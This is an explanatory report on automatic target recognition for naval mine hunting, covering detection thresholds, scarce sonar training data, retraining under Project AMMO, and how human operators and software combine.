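Few public figures show detection by seabed type. The maps by Guerneve and colleagues show where detection is better or worse, but for simulated objects. The US Navy tested the Knifefish mine-hunting vehicle near the entrance to Boston harbour in 2019, over 12 missions in two areas. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, approved the test plan and reviewed the results. Its report, *Knifefish UUV* (2019), states that both areas resembled those in which the developers had tuned the software, so the office could not say how well the software would perform elsewhere. The test also provided no data on whether the system could distinguish mines from mine-like objects and clutter, and too little data to assess detection at different burial depths.

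The detailed results went into a classified report, and DOT&E (2023) planned another on the effectiveness of a newer towed sonar. Secrecy makes sense because an enemy could use the figures to decide where to lay mines, but it prevents outsiders from checking claims about performance. Even people with access to a classified report lack any data that the test did not collect. According to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, the navy did not operationally test the ship's mine countermeasures equipment in the 2025 financial year, the same year it certified that equipment to replace the *Avengers* in the Gulf.

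### What each error costs

A missed mine can sink a ship and kill its crew. Kazianis (2026) writes in *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* that mines have damaged more US warships than everything else combined. A false alarm mostly wastes time and perhaps an explosive charge, though the blast could also damage a wreck or a seabed cable.

Inspection can be dangerous too. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes small teams of divers who approached suspected mines from inflatable boats, mostly at night, and attached explosives to them. If each of the 80 false alarms in the example takes two hours to inspect, the total is 160 hours, nearly a week of continuous work. The delay also affects shipping. *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) puts normal traffic through the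 strait at about 138 ships a day.

Mine hunting puts finding every mine ahead of avoiding false alarms, because a ship may strike a missed mine before anyone surveys the channel again. Other kinds of recognition software have the opposite priorities. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes a program that searches satellite images for internal waves, which travel beneath the sea's surface. Missing one does little harm because the satellite passes over the same place again 12 days later, whereas each false alarm wastes an expert's time. The developers therefore keep detection probability at 80 per cent or above and concentrate on precision.

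These costs lead to a rule for the threshold. Let *C* be the cost of missing a mine, *c* the cost of inspecting a false alarm, and *p* the probability that a contact is a mine. Ignoring the contact has an expected cost of *pC*, while inspecting it wastes (1 − *p*)*c* on average. Inspection is therefore worthwhile when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *C*)

Suppose a missed mine has a 1 in 100 chance of sinking a $200 million ship. Its expected cost is $2 million, not counting lives. If an inspection costs $10,000, a missed mine costs 200 times as much as a false alarm, so the navy should inspect any contact with more than about a 0.5 per cent chance of being a mine. If heavier traffic raises the chance of a sinking to 5 in 100, the ratio rises to 1,000 and the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. These thresholds apply to the true probability that a contact in the channel is a mine, so the navy cannot use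 the network's raw score in its place.

Moving from the high to the middle threshold in the table adds about 54 false alarms for each extra mine found, which is worthwhile at a ratio of either 200 or 1,000. Moving from the middle to the low threshold adds about 470 for each extra mine, which is worthwhile only at 1,000. The best threshold may therefore differ between a quiet harbour and a crowded strait, even with the same sonar, software and seabed.

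The rule assumes a crew can inspect everything on the list. At the low threshold, the software in the example reports about 277 contacts, which would take 554 hours to inspect at two hours each. If the commander has only 200 hours, most contacts will go uninspected, and the extra mine may be among them. More vehicles or a second sonar pass could help more than a lower threshold. Some commanders may also refuse to put a value on a crew's lives. They can instead set a minimum detection probability and ask for the fewest false alarms the software can achieve at that level.

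### Who chooses the threshold

Engineers may set the threshold without presenting it as a choice about risk. Moore and colleagues report results at the threshold that gives the highest F1 score. F1 is twice the number of mines found, divided by that same figure plus the false alarms and the missed mines, so a missed mine and a false alarm lower the score equally. Of the three thresholds in the table, the high one has the best F1, at 0.49, although it misses 1.7 of the 10 mines. F1 is useful for comparing networks, but it is a poor basis for setting a navy's threshold because a missed mine can sink a ship, while a false alarm wastes a dive.

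The officials who write a system's requirements also influence the balance between missed mines and false alarms. DOT&E's *AN/WLD-1(V)1 Remote Mine-hunting System (RMS)* criticised a mid-2000s requirement that set no maximum for the number of harmless objects reported as mine-like per square mile. The system could meet the requirement while reporting so many that a commander avoided a safe area. DOT&E recommended setting a limit. If the requirement limited only false alarms, however, a manufacturer would have an incentive to raise the threshold, which would make the system miss more mines.

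Operators can adjust for local conditions. In the system Guerneve and colleagues describe, an operator sets the detection probability below which the vehicle automatically returns to an area for more data. In *Human-in-the-loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition*, Tellez (2019) divided images from real exercises between people and software according to a map of seabed difficulty. But an operator who has spent a shift rejecting rocks has a reason to raise the threshold, and may not know how many ships will use the channel.

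Software could also change the balance between missed mines and false alarms by itself. In Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a 2023 call for proposals from small companies, the US Navy sought programs that learn from operators' decisions in the field and adjust detection and false alarms. If operators reject many contacts on a rocky seabed, such a program might learn to report fewer objects there, including fewer mines, without anyone having decided to accept the lower detection probability.

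The commander who will decide whether to open the channel is better placed to set the balance between missed mines and false alarms, because they know how urgent the passage is and which ships will go through. Engineers can then convert the commander's limit into a threshold score for that sonar and seabed, and record any later change. For the conversion, they need detection and false alarm rates measured in similar conditions, which the Knifefish test did not provide.

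## Few labelled examples, unfamiliar seabeds and retraining

Engineers need sonar images of mines that someone has already identified to measure a program's detection probability, and many more to train it, but they have very few. Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, trained networks on 336,298 image patches from 106 missions, of which only 2,791 showed targets. The public side-scan collection that Kwon and colleagues used has 1,170 images, and 866 of them contain no labelled object.

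### Why labels are scarce

A navy that finds a live mine wants to destroy it rather than collect images of it from many angles, so live mines contribute little to training. Many images of mines instead show dummies that a crew laid for an exercise. The crew recorded where it put them, which supplies the labels, but there are few dummies and the same ones appear repeatedly. A dummy recovered within days has also had little time to sink into the seabed or gather weed.

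According to Zhang, the early collections came mainly from US Navy and NATO test ranges and showed a few types of mine, such as the Manta, on flat sand. Military secrecy kept most of these collections from outside researchers. Collecting new images is slow because SAS needs a very steady course, and a day at sea often yields only a few dozen usable patches. Zhang's own collection, SCTD 3.0, has grown to just over 10,000 since 2023. An uncrewed boat towed the sonar over mud, fine sand, gravel and rock, in waters chosen because they were not sensitive. Most of the objects are plain shapes such as cones and cylinders, but some are real objects such as fish cages and sea anchors.

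A diver or a camera is needed to identify an object that nobody laid on purpose. Without either, a person has to label it from the sonar image alone. *RSOD* (2026), a study of sonar detection with few labels, warns that non-experts cannot reliably tell similar classes apart. Bryan, Haines and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic recognition of underwater munitions from multi-view sonar surveys*, call labelling "time consuming and inaccurate".

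Even a low rate of labelling errors matters when targets are rare. Mislabelling one in 200 pieces of clutter in Zimmerman's training data as targets would have added about 1,670 false targets to the 2,791 true ones, so more than a third of the examples labelled as targets would have been rocks or debris. Labelling a real mine as clutter trains the network to ignore it.

### Different seabeds, different sonars

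With few examples, a network can score well in training by memorising accidental details, a failure known as overfitting. If every dummy mine lay on the same flat sand, the network may treat flat sand as evidence of a mine. Engineers may not notice the error until the vehicle searches somewhere else.

Even a well-trained network can perform worse when the data at sea differ from its training data. Engineers call this difference domain shift. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) lists the make of sonar, its frequency and the local environment among the causes. Burial is another cause. The Manta whose shadow is nearly two and a half metres long on firm sand casts one of only 1.2 metres if it has sunk halfway into mud. A network whose training images show Mantas only on sand may mistake the half-buried one for a low rock.

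SCTD 3.0 shows how much a network's performance can change with sonar frequency. Zhang gave separate labels to objects whose material produced especially strong echoes. For cones of this kind, the network's average precision was 0.981 at 240 kilohertz, but a network trained and tested at 450 kilohertz reached only 0.665. Part of the drop may be because the collection had only 31 of these cones at the higher frequency. It had only two cubes at that frequency, and cubes scored zero because the network mistook one for a cylinder and the other for a line. Zhang also planned to train networks at one frequency and test them at the other, and reports a significant loss of performance across frequencies, but gives no figures.

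In its 2023 call for recognition software, US Navy SBIR acknowledged that existing software was made for uniform seabeds with little marine life and did worse in cluttered coastal water. When a bidder asked whether the sensors might change, the navy replied that it did not expect software to work on kinds of data it had not been trained on.

### Tiny networks or large ones

One response to the shortage is to use a smaller network. In 2021 Williams argued for "tiny" convolutional networks in sonar recognition, reasoning that a network with fewer parameters is less able to memorise a small training set. Most later research on SAS continued to use fairly small networks for the same reason.

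Moore and colleagues tested the opposite approach in September 2026, drawing on a finding called double descent. As engineers add parameters, a network's error on new data first falls, then rises as the network nears the size at which it can just fit every training example. Near that size, very few parameter settings fit all the examples, and those that do can give erratic answers for inputs that lie between the examples. With far more parameters, many settings fit, training tends to arrive at a smoother one, and the error falls again.

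Their 500,000 patches came from three locations with different seabeds and water conditions. The locations had similar numbers of targets but very different amounts of clutter, so the team evened out the clutter until each location had about 18,500 patches, roughly 3,500 of them targets. They trained every network on two locations and tested it on the third, rotating until each location had been the test. This is harder than testing on patches from familiar surveys, and much closer to what happens when a navy sends its vehicles to a new sea.

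The comparison covered 14 networks of six designs, with 22 million to 303 million parameters, and two smaller networks from earlier research, one of them Williams's. The table shows average precision out of 100 for some of these networks. Ranking the patches at random would score about 19, because 7 in every 37 were targets.

| Network | Parameters | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on photographs | Pretrained, with further tuning |
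|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 23 million | 57.6 | 74.8 | 79.9 |
| ResNeXt-152 | 58 million | 53.2 | 71.4 | 89.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 88 million | 19.7 | 78.6 | 84.4 |
| Swin-Base | 87 million | 52.2 | 75.9 | 84.7 |
| ViT-Small | 22 million | 50.7 | 52.0 | 67.6 |
| ViT-Large | 303 million | 54.0 | 63.0 | 67.1 |

Williams's network, with under a million parameters, scored 55.4.

Pretraining means starting from a network that has already learned another task, in this case sorting the ordinary photographs in a collection called ImageNet. A network that can already pick out edges, corners and blobs needs fewer sonar examples, even though photographs contain no acoustic shadows. Without pretraining, ConvNeXt-Base did hardly better than chance. Pretraining raised the average precision of all 14 networks. Moore and colleagues write that it also raised every F1 score, but in their results ViT-Small's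 fell from 68.5 to 64.5. Pretraining on photographs worked better than pretraining on radar or medical ultrasound images, which look more like sonar, perhaps because ImageNet is much larger and more varied.

The last column shows results with regularisation, which is meant to keep a network from memorising its training images. During training, the team randomly switched off parts of the network, shrank its parameters slightly at each step, and altered the images. ResNeXt-152 gained 18 points from this.

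These results are stronger evidence that pretraining and regularisation help than that size does. When trained from scratch, none of the 14 large networks scored above 58, barely better than the tiny network's score. ViT-Large has nearly 14 times as many parameters as ViT-Small and did slightly worse. ResNeXt-152 outperformed the smaller ResNeXt only after regularisation, and although it had the highest average precision, it ranked fifth on F1. The paper gives a single figure for the tiny network and does not show how pretraining affected it, so comparing it with the larger networks does not separate the effect of size from that of pretraining.

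The scores are probably also too high for a new seabed. The team chose each network's settings by average F1 on the same three locations used for testing. They decided whether to pretrain, tried nine combinations of regularisation strengths, then tried altered images, keeping whatever scored best. A navy cannot tune its software this way on a channel it has not yet searched. The F1 scores also depend on thresholds chosen with hindsight, and the test sets held far less clutter than a real survey would. The validation set was more realistic, with 159 pieces of clutter per target, but the team used it to check for overfitting and reported no scores from it.

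### A stricter comparison

Zimmerman and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, kept the clutter at its natural proportion. They divided 148 missions by location, so no mission contributed to both training and testing. The test set had 67,083 patches and 431 targets, about 155 pieces of clutter for each target. They trained every network three times from different random starting points, which shows how much of the difference between two networks could be due to chance.

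The large network was DINOv3, a transformer with 300 million parameters pretrained on 1.7 billion images from the web. Used unchanged, with only a simple classifier on top, it had an average precision of 0.300. A network with 11 million parameters trained only on sonar data reached 0.563. Pretraining on photographs, even at this scale, therefore helped little until the network was adapted to sonar.

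The team adapted DINOv3 using low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains only a small correction to some of them. One block of DINOv3's parameters is a 1,024 by 1,024 grid of over a million numbers. Its correction is the product of two narrow grids, 1,024 by 4 and 4 by 1,024, which have 8,192 numbers between them. Across the whole network, this left 786,000 numbers to train, about 0.26 per cent of the total, and average precision rose to 0.686. Retraining all 300 million parameters gave 0.698, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

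The adapted network also did not clearly beat TinyViT, a much smaller network with 21 million parameters and ordinary pretraining. TinyViT reached 0.640, and the large network led by an average of 0.046, with an uncertainty of ±0.113. TinyViT is still far bigger than Williams's network, so neither study has tested a tiny network with the same advantages. For now, there is good reason to pretrain and adapt a network of moderate size, but much less reason to put a very large one on a vehicle.

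The result also shows an operator's workload more realistically. With the threshold set to find 85 per cent of the targets, the adapted network found about 366, missed 65 and raised roughly 640 false alarms. It wrongly reported only about 1 per cent of the clutter, but because targets were so rare, nearly two in three of its reports were false. The team set the threshold using the test data, which makes this figure slightly optimistic.

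To reduce false alarms, Zimmerman and colleagues also tried training further on the 5,000 pieces of clutter that their network scored as most mine-like, but this worked no better than training on 5,000 random pieces. They explain that the network had already fitted all of those patches, so it could learn little more from even the hardest ones. New images from places where the network fails may be more useful.

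### Stretching the examples that exist

Engineers can make several training images from one by altering it, a technique called augmentation. Some alterations are consistent with the physics of sonar, such as flipping a patch along the vehicle's track, which leaves the shadow pointing away from the sonar. Rotating the patch by 40 degrees points the shadow in the wrong direction.

*A Comparison of Data Augmentation Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Moore, Vetaw and Malof, 2026) compares twelve methods on 37,271 patches, of which 1,660 showed targets. Zooming in or out helped most, although the lowest setting makes a Manta mine look half a metre wide. With the Swin-Base model, zooming raised average precision from 74.8 to 84.7. Adding three more methods, including one that pastes a shrunken patch over another, raised it to 86.3.

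The same combination of augmentations failed on ResNet-152, a convolutional network. The network scored 28.0 with the full combination, compared with 29.6 without augmentation and 44.6 with zoom alone. A combination tuned for one network may therefore be useless for another. The team also divided the patches at random into two halves, so images of the same stretch of seabed, or even the same object, could appear in both. This makes the scores a poor guide to how the networks would perform at a new location.

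Simulation can produce any number of perfectly labelled images. Bryan and colleagues used it to pretrain a network on sonar images without labels. They modelled bombs and shells on the seabed and produced 18,000 images, showing each scene from three positions. The network received two views and had to predict the third, which it could do only by learning how objects cast highlights and shadows. The team then trained it to classify munitions using up to 700 labelled images. It did better than a network pretrained to reproduce its input and one without pretraining, but its accuracy levelled off at around 80 per cent. Speckle and noise, which every real sonar image contains, reduced accuracy most.

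The test images were also simulated, so the experiment is weak evidence of performance at sea. Zhang notes that simulations often fail to reproduce marine growth, echoes arriving by several paths, and changes in the speed of sound, and that detectors trained only on simulated images often do poorly on real ones. Simulated data may be safer as a supplement to real data. Kwon and colleagues mixed about 256,000 simulated patches with 153,000 unlabelled real ones to prepare a small network. On three classes, its F1 score was 0.820, against 0.810 for a version of DINOv3 that they had trained further on labelled patches. With only 110 test patches, that gap is weak evidence that the small network is better.

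Unlabelled seabed images cost far less than labelled images of mines, and several groups have tried to train networks on them. *BenthicDINO* (2026) describes a network trained on images of natural seabed with almost no manufactured objects. The network was then used to outline shipwrecks in images from a different sonar, with only a small final stage trained on labelled examples. Its outlines scored 0.423 for overlap with the true ones, measured as a share of their combined area, compared with 0.411 for a standard network trained on the wreck images themselves. The narrow lead is encouraging because the first network had not been trained on wrecks before the final stage, but a wreck is a far larger target than a mine.

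Further training on unlabelled data can also make a network worse. When Kwon and colleagues trained DINOv3 further on their unlabelled sonar patches, its performance fell by 10 to 13 points. But similar training by Zimmerman and colleagues raised average precision from 0.300 to 0.635. Kwon's patches came from 1,170 images, whereas Zimmerman's came from 106 missions, and a large network may need that variety to learn something new without losing what it learned earlier.

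Another approach is to let a program label its own data. In *RSOD*, a "teacher" network labels unmarked images and a "student" network learns from the labels that seem reliable. With 5 per cent of the human labels, the method performed about as well as a baseline trained on all of them. The danger for mine hunting is that a teacher that misses a type of mine will label it as seabed, and the student will learn to miss it too.

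### Mines of an unknown type

Augmentation cannot produce examples of a mine whose design nobody has recorded. Researchers could test for this by removing one type of mine from the training data entirely and checking whether the network still reports it. Moore and colleagues tested on a new location, which does not measure how the network handles an unfamiliar type of mine.

An ordinary classifier must assign every patch to one of the classes it was trained on. Engineers can add a class for "other" objects, but as *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) points out, nobody can train on every possible unknown. The simplest safeguard is to treat a patch as unknown when no class scores highly. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that this assumes unfamiliar objects get low scores, but they often do not.

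The arithmetic explains why. Suppose that a network produces a raw value *a* for "mine" and *b* for "clutter". It usually converts them into a mine score of

*p* = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

A familiar mine with raw values of 8 and 6 scores 0.88. An object that barely resembles either class, with raw values of 1 and −1, also scores 0.88, because the score depends only on the difference between the two values. The score therefore doesn't show that the second object is unfamiliar.

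*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* proposed OpenMax, which records the typical pattern of a network's raw output values for each class and how far genuine members deviate from it. If a new object deviates more than almost all genuine members do, OpenMax moves some of its score for that class to an "unknown" class. Another method, null space analysis, measures how much of an input the network's layers discard, which tends to be more for unfamiliar inputs. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* cites a study in which null space analysis detected unknown objects in sonar images better than two other methods.

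Many other applications can discard objects they label as unknown, but a mine-hunting program should pass them to a person, because they may be new kinds of mine. On an unfamiliar seabed, the network will also label many rocks as unknown, and the list may grow too long to check. Labelling objects as unknown is therefore most useful once the network has some experience of the local seabed.

### Retraining through Project AMMO

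Navies can get that experience by retraining the software on images from the place where they are using it. The US Navy began to do so in 2022 with Project AMMO, short for Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations. Verdict (2024) reported that the navy was concerned about inaccurate models that were slow to adapt, and turned to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. At an exhibition in April 2024, Doug Beck, then the unit's director, said that crews used to take the software out of the vehicle and post it to engineers, who sent it back six months later (Taylor, 2024).

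In a retraining cycle, engineers monitor the model's performance, label images from the new area, train a new version, test it, and release it to the vehicles. *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, an account by Fiddler AI, which supplied monitoring tools, states that the navy had struggled to monitor and improve its models once they were in use.

Monitoring is difficult because nobody at sea knows for certain which objects are mines. Engineers can see that the number of contacts has doubled, that scores have drifted, or that operators are rejecting more reports than usual. These signs reveal false alarms but not missed mines.

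The new labels can have the same gap, because operators mostly judge contacts that the model has reported. A retraining set built from their decisions therefore includes the model's false alarms and correct detections but few of the targets it missed. To correct this, someone has to search a sample of complete images, including areas where the model reported nothing, and label what they find.

Training on the new data can also make a network perform worse on the old. A model adjusted for a rocky channel may get worse on sand, a problem if the vehicle's next task is a sandy harbour. The Navy SBIR program asked for software that could learn in the field without losing earlier performance. Engineers usually mix old examples with new ones to limit this loss.

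Government officials have given fairly consistent accounts of the gain in speed. Commander Eli Ford of the navy's explosive disposal programme said that teams at an exercise in autumn 2023 gathered sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned them to operators. Edwards reported in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers* that the new tools cut update time by 97 per cent, which would turn six months into five or six days. Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg in 2024 that an update took less than a week and that vehicles could receive a new model by radio link when they surfaced. Sailors still reviewed the images, but Alex Campbell, the unit's navy lead, said that the software had halved the time needed to search the seabed and that missions used ten fewer sailors and were two days shorter.

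The main supplier's figures vary more. Domino Data Lab (2024) said that deploying a model took two weeks, down from six months, and retraining one took two weeks, down from twelve. By August 2026, its *Mean time to effect* (2026) gave six days for each. Thomas Robinson, the company's chief operating officer, claimed that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". Stone's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) noted that a navy spokesman had no immediate comment. Robinson's example depends on the navy having images of Iranian mines to train on.

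These figures all measure how quickly a new model becomes available, not how many more mines it finds. Halving the search time is a benefit, but a program can also save time by reporting fewer contacts, so readers need the detection probability as well to judge that figure.

After the updates became faster, a $16.5 million award in 2025 widened the project beyond mines, Axios reported in *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push*. The navy's April 2026 contract is smaller than the headlines suggested. The Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* lists a first year worth $16.6 million and four optional years, which would bring the total to $99.7 million only if the navy takes up all of them. The notice describes machine learning for systems throughout the department and does not mention mines.

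### What a few days of testing can show

Suppose a retrained model is ready on the fifth day and the commander wants to be 95 per cent confident that it detects at least 95 per cent of mines. A test on 59 mines would be enough if the model found them all, because a model that detected exactly 95 per cent would find all 59 less than one time in twenty (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If it missed one, the test would need 93 mines. The mines must be separate and on a similar seabed, since 59 images of one dummy mine mostly repeat the same test. A crew is unlikely to be able to lay and survey that many dummies in the remaining day or two.

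Clutter is so plentiful that a single survey can give a good estimate of the false alarm rate. But a quick test gives a poor estimate of how often the system misses mines, which is the more dangerous error, and a team under pressure to show progress may report only the false alarm rate.

In that time, engineers can still run the new model on stored images to check whether it misses any mines that the old one found. They can insert simulated mines into images of the new seabed, as Guerneve and colleagues did. They can also run both models on the latest survey and have a person examine every patch where they disagree. However, stored images cover only old seabeds and known mines, simulated mines may be too easy to detect, and a model and its retrained version may miss the same object. These checks can justify rejecting a bad update, but they cannot establish the detection probability in the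 new channel.

Somebody has to decide whether that is enough. Edwards lists Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as the developers of the recognition models. Weights & Biases, another supplier, reports that its software passed government acceptance tests covering functionality, security and automated deployment. Those tests covered the tools for managing models, so passing them does not show that a particular model can find mines. The project's public announcements do not name an officer who accepts new models for use or give a minimum detection probability for them.

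Developers should not decide alone which retrained version to use, because they are likely to choose the one that scores best on the data they have. A navy office could test each version on labelled images that the developers never see. Navy SBIR planned a similar arrangement in 2023, with the government supplying the correct answers for validation. But with weekly updates, developers would take the same hidden test about fifty times a year and gradually learn what passes, so the office would have to keep adding images of new mines and seabeds.

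Its approval would mean that a version is fit for certain sonars, seabeds and types of mine. The commander on the spot would then have to judge whether the channel is close enough to those conditions, and be free to keep the older model if it is not. But the commander will be under pressure to accept the update. According to Domino Data Lab, the navy's AI strategy of July 2026 measures success by the time from sensor data to operational effect, and holding back an update lengthens that time.

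Fast updates also complicate the record of a search. If a vehicle surfaces halfway through surveying a channel and receives a new model, the two halves of the channel have different detection probabilities, and the results of an operational test completed months earlier may not apply to either. The survey record has to show which version searched each stretch of seabed. If engineers later discover that one version missed a type of mine, the navy can then run the stored images through a better model and send vehicles back to any new contacts.

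## What an operator's check adds

An operator who checks only the software's list can remove false alarms but cannot find a mine that the software missed. Operators also sometimes dismiss a real mine as a rock. The number of mines on the final list depends on what the operator sees and on whether the software's marks appear before or after the operator searches the image.

### At the screen

The operator usually starts with a small patch of the sonar image and its score. The University of Birmingham's *A new human interface concept for subsea unmanned operations* describes a simulated command table for this work. The table lists targets in order of probability, and selecting one can bring up the sonar image, depth data and the probability that the object matches a known type of mine. The wider image is useful because a shadow that looks like a mine's in a small patch may belong to one ridge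 in a field of sand ripples.

An earlier survey of the same channel also helps, since an object that lay there before the threat arose is unlikely to be a new mine. Operators compare the old and new images side by side, or lay the old one over the new on a transparent sheet. Barrett (2008), in *Development of a Human Performance Model as a Baseline*, explains that side-by-side comparison takes much longer when the two surveys ran in different directions, and that an object looks smaller if the sonar passed higher above the seabed. Small navigation errors also prevent a program from matching objects by position alone.

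The operator can accept the contact as mine-like, reject it, or ask for another look, which may mean another dive. If the display shows the full image, the operator can also add a contact the software missed.

How long the check takes depends mostly on how much of the image the operator has to read. In the earlier example of a 20-square-kilometre channel, an operator who spends 30 seconds on each contact would need about 45 minutes for the 89 contacts produced at the middle threshold, and well over two hours for the 277 produced at the low threshold. The vehicle needs almost 40 hours to record all the images, so an operator who scrolls through them all at four times the recording speed would need nine or ten hours.

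Operators, like the software, have to learn largely from images of dummy mines. Experience at sea also teaches them more about mistaking rocks for mines than about missing mines, because the objects they accept are soon checked with a camera, but nobody goes back to look at the ones they reject.

### Three ways to combine a person with software

Suppose that a channel holds 100 mines and the software reports 90 of them.

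The arrangement that requires the least work from the operator shows them only the contacts that the software flagged. If the software flags 90 per cent of the real mines and the operator accepts 95 per cent of those, together they detect 85.5 per cent (0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855). The check lowers the detection probability by 4.5 percentage points, and its benefit is a shorter list of false alarms.

That benefit may not be worth the loss. In the earlier example of 10 mines among 1,590 pieces of clutter, a threshold that finds nine of the mines also raises about 35 false alarms. An operator who rejects 80 per cent of those saves the crew 28 inspections, or 56 hours at two hours each, but also dismisses 0.45 of a mine on average. If missing a mine is 200 times as bad as inspecting a false alarm, that loss is as bad as 90 inspections, which outweighs the 28 saved. A crew with time to inspect every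 flagged contact would do better without the check.

The check is more useful when engineers lower the software's threshold to take advantage of it. At the low threshold, the same operator would cut the list from 9.9 mines and 267 false alarms to 9.4 mines and 53 false alarms. The operator and software together would then have almost the same detection probability as the software alone at the middle threshold, with a third fewer false alarms.

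In another arrangement, the operator reviews every image with the software's marks drawn on it, and has a chance of finding the ten mines the software left unmarked. An operator who finds eight of them brings the total found to 93.5. An operator who looks only at the marks still finds 85.5, after many more hours of work.

The operator can also search the images without seeing the software's results. The crew then merges the two lists, keeping every contact on either. If an operator working alone finds 80 per cent of the mines, and the two sets of misses are independent, only 2 per cent are missed by both (0.10 × 0.20) and the merged list has 98 mines. If the operator misses everything the software missed, the merged list has 90 and the operator's search has added none.

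| What the operator does | Software's 10 missed mines that the operator finds | Mines on the final list |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only flagged contacts | 0 | 85.5 |
| Reviews every image with marks | 0 | 85.5 |
| Reviews every image with marks | 8 | 93.5 |
| Searches separately, then merges | 0 | 90 |
| Searches separately, then merges | 5 | 95 |
| Searches separately, then merges | 8 | 98 |

Part of the advantage of separate search comes from keeping every contact that either the software or the operator reports. The merged list includes all 90 mines the software found, whereas an operator who reviews marked images may dismiss some. It also includes both sets of false alarms. If the crew kept only the contacts that both reported, it would have far fewer false alarms but, assuming independent misses, only 72 mines.

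The operator's misses are unlikely to be independent of the software's, because both work from the same sonar data. A mine buried in mud or hidden behind a ripple is hard for both to detect, and both may have learned from images of the same few dummy mines. A navy could measure the overlap by laying dummies, having the operator and the software search separately, and counting how many of the software's misses the operator found. But a test with 50 dummies would produce only about five software misses, too few for a reliable estimate. Until a navy has pooled many such tests, it should plan on a figure well below 98.

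### Experiments with sonar images

In *On human perception and automatic target recognition*, Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014) developed strategies for giving some images to people and others to software, drawing on the different strengths of human and computer perception. They demonstrated these strategies on a real recognition task with people acting as operators.

Tellez based the map of seabed difficulty that divided images between people and software on lacunarity, a measure of how uneven and gappy a texture is. The images came from exercises on the Belgian continental shelf. A follow-up, Lopera Tellez (2019), in *Underwater threat recognition*, also sorted the images by pixel size: up to 5 centimetres, 5 to 10, and larger. A Manta mine is about 20 pixels across at 5 centimetres per pixel but only about 10 at 10 centimetres, so both the operator and the software have less detail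 to work with. Both studies concluded that the operator should remain integral to recognition and that software can extend what people achieve.

Dividing the images between the software and an operator saves time because the operator reads fewer of them, but it does not provide a check on the software. Suppose that half the mines lie on sand, where the software finds 95 per cent, and half among rocks, where it finds 60 per cent, while an operator finds 85 per cent on either. If the software searches the sand images and the operator searches the rock images, together they find 90 per cent of the mines, compared with 77.5 per cent for the software alone and 85 per cent for the operator alone. But nobody looks for the 5 per cent of mines on sand that the software missed, and if the map wrongly labels a rocky area as easy, nobody checks that area either.

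Barngrover et al. (2013), in *A Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) for the Detection of Mine-Like Objects*, had six people rapidly screen image patches selected by a detector based on Haar features. Electrodes recorded their brain activity as the patches flashed up, and a program converted each person's response into an "interest score". According to R&D World's *Computer scientists speed up mine detection*, the data consisted of 450 images with 150 inert mines, and each patch stayed on the screen for about a fifth of a second.

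Some participants improved the detector's results and others made them worse. The team also trained a classifier on the Haar features and the interest scores together, which did better than both the detector alone and the detector paired with its best participant. But the combined classifier used scores from five or six people at once, so some of the gain may have come from having more viewers. The experiment also kept targets at 4 per cent of the patches by adding patches known to contain no target. On a real mission the proportion is unknown beforehand, and Barngrover et al. suggest estimating it from earlier missions.

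Barrett also found large differences between people. Thirty-one students and members of the public compared ten pairs of side-scan images, looking for two new objects in each pair. They found 87 per cent of one type of object but only 37 and 30 per cent of the other two. A model based on clutter, object type and changes in the sonar's path predicted the results only roughly, and adding each participant's identity improved it greatly. The participants were not trained mine hunters, who may differ less, but a navy that assumes a single detection probability for "the operator" should at least check how much its own operators vary. Chacko and Grabert compared their neural network with only one experienced operator, so the result might have been different with another.

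### Rare mines and trusted marks

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared in half the images, 16 per cent when they appeared in one in ten, and 30 per cent when they appeared in one in a hundred. One explanation is that searchers give up sooner when they rarely find anything, and eye-tracking supports this. Another is that they want stronger evidence before they report a target. The effect also appears outside the laboratory. When researchers inserted a mammogram with a known cancer into normal clinical work, trained readers missed it 30 per cent of the time.

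The best measurements of this effect come from laboratories and medicine, and mine hunters may behave differently. If they show the same effect, that is one reason to let software filter the contacts first. Mines make up fewer than 1 per cent of the contacts in the example but about 11 per cent of the software's reports at the middle threshold, so an operator working through those reports encounters mines more often than one searching the full images.

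Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, can make an operator accept a false mark from the software or overlook a mine the software did not mark. Kunar measured both errors by asking 20 untrained students to search 1,000 mammograms, of which 100 contained a cancer. Red boxes marked the right place for 60 of the cancers and the wrong place for 20, and the other 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy mammograms had a box. The students missed few cancers inside a box and many more when the box was misplaced or missing. They also raised more false alarms on healthy mammograms that had a box.

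Expertise does not necessarily keep people from trusting the software too much. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, tested 12 expert analysts of radar images. When the software's marks were more reliable, the analysts found more targets but also raised more false alarms, which suggests they had become readier to accept its marks. In another radar experiment, by the US Air Force's Armstrong Laboratory, people whose cues were all false did worse than people with no cues.

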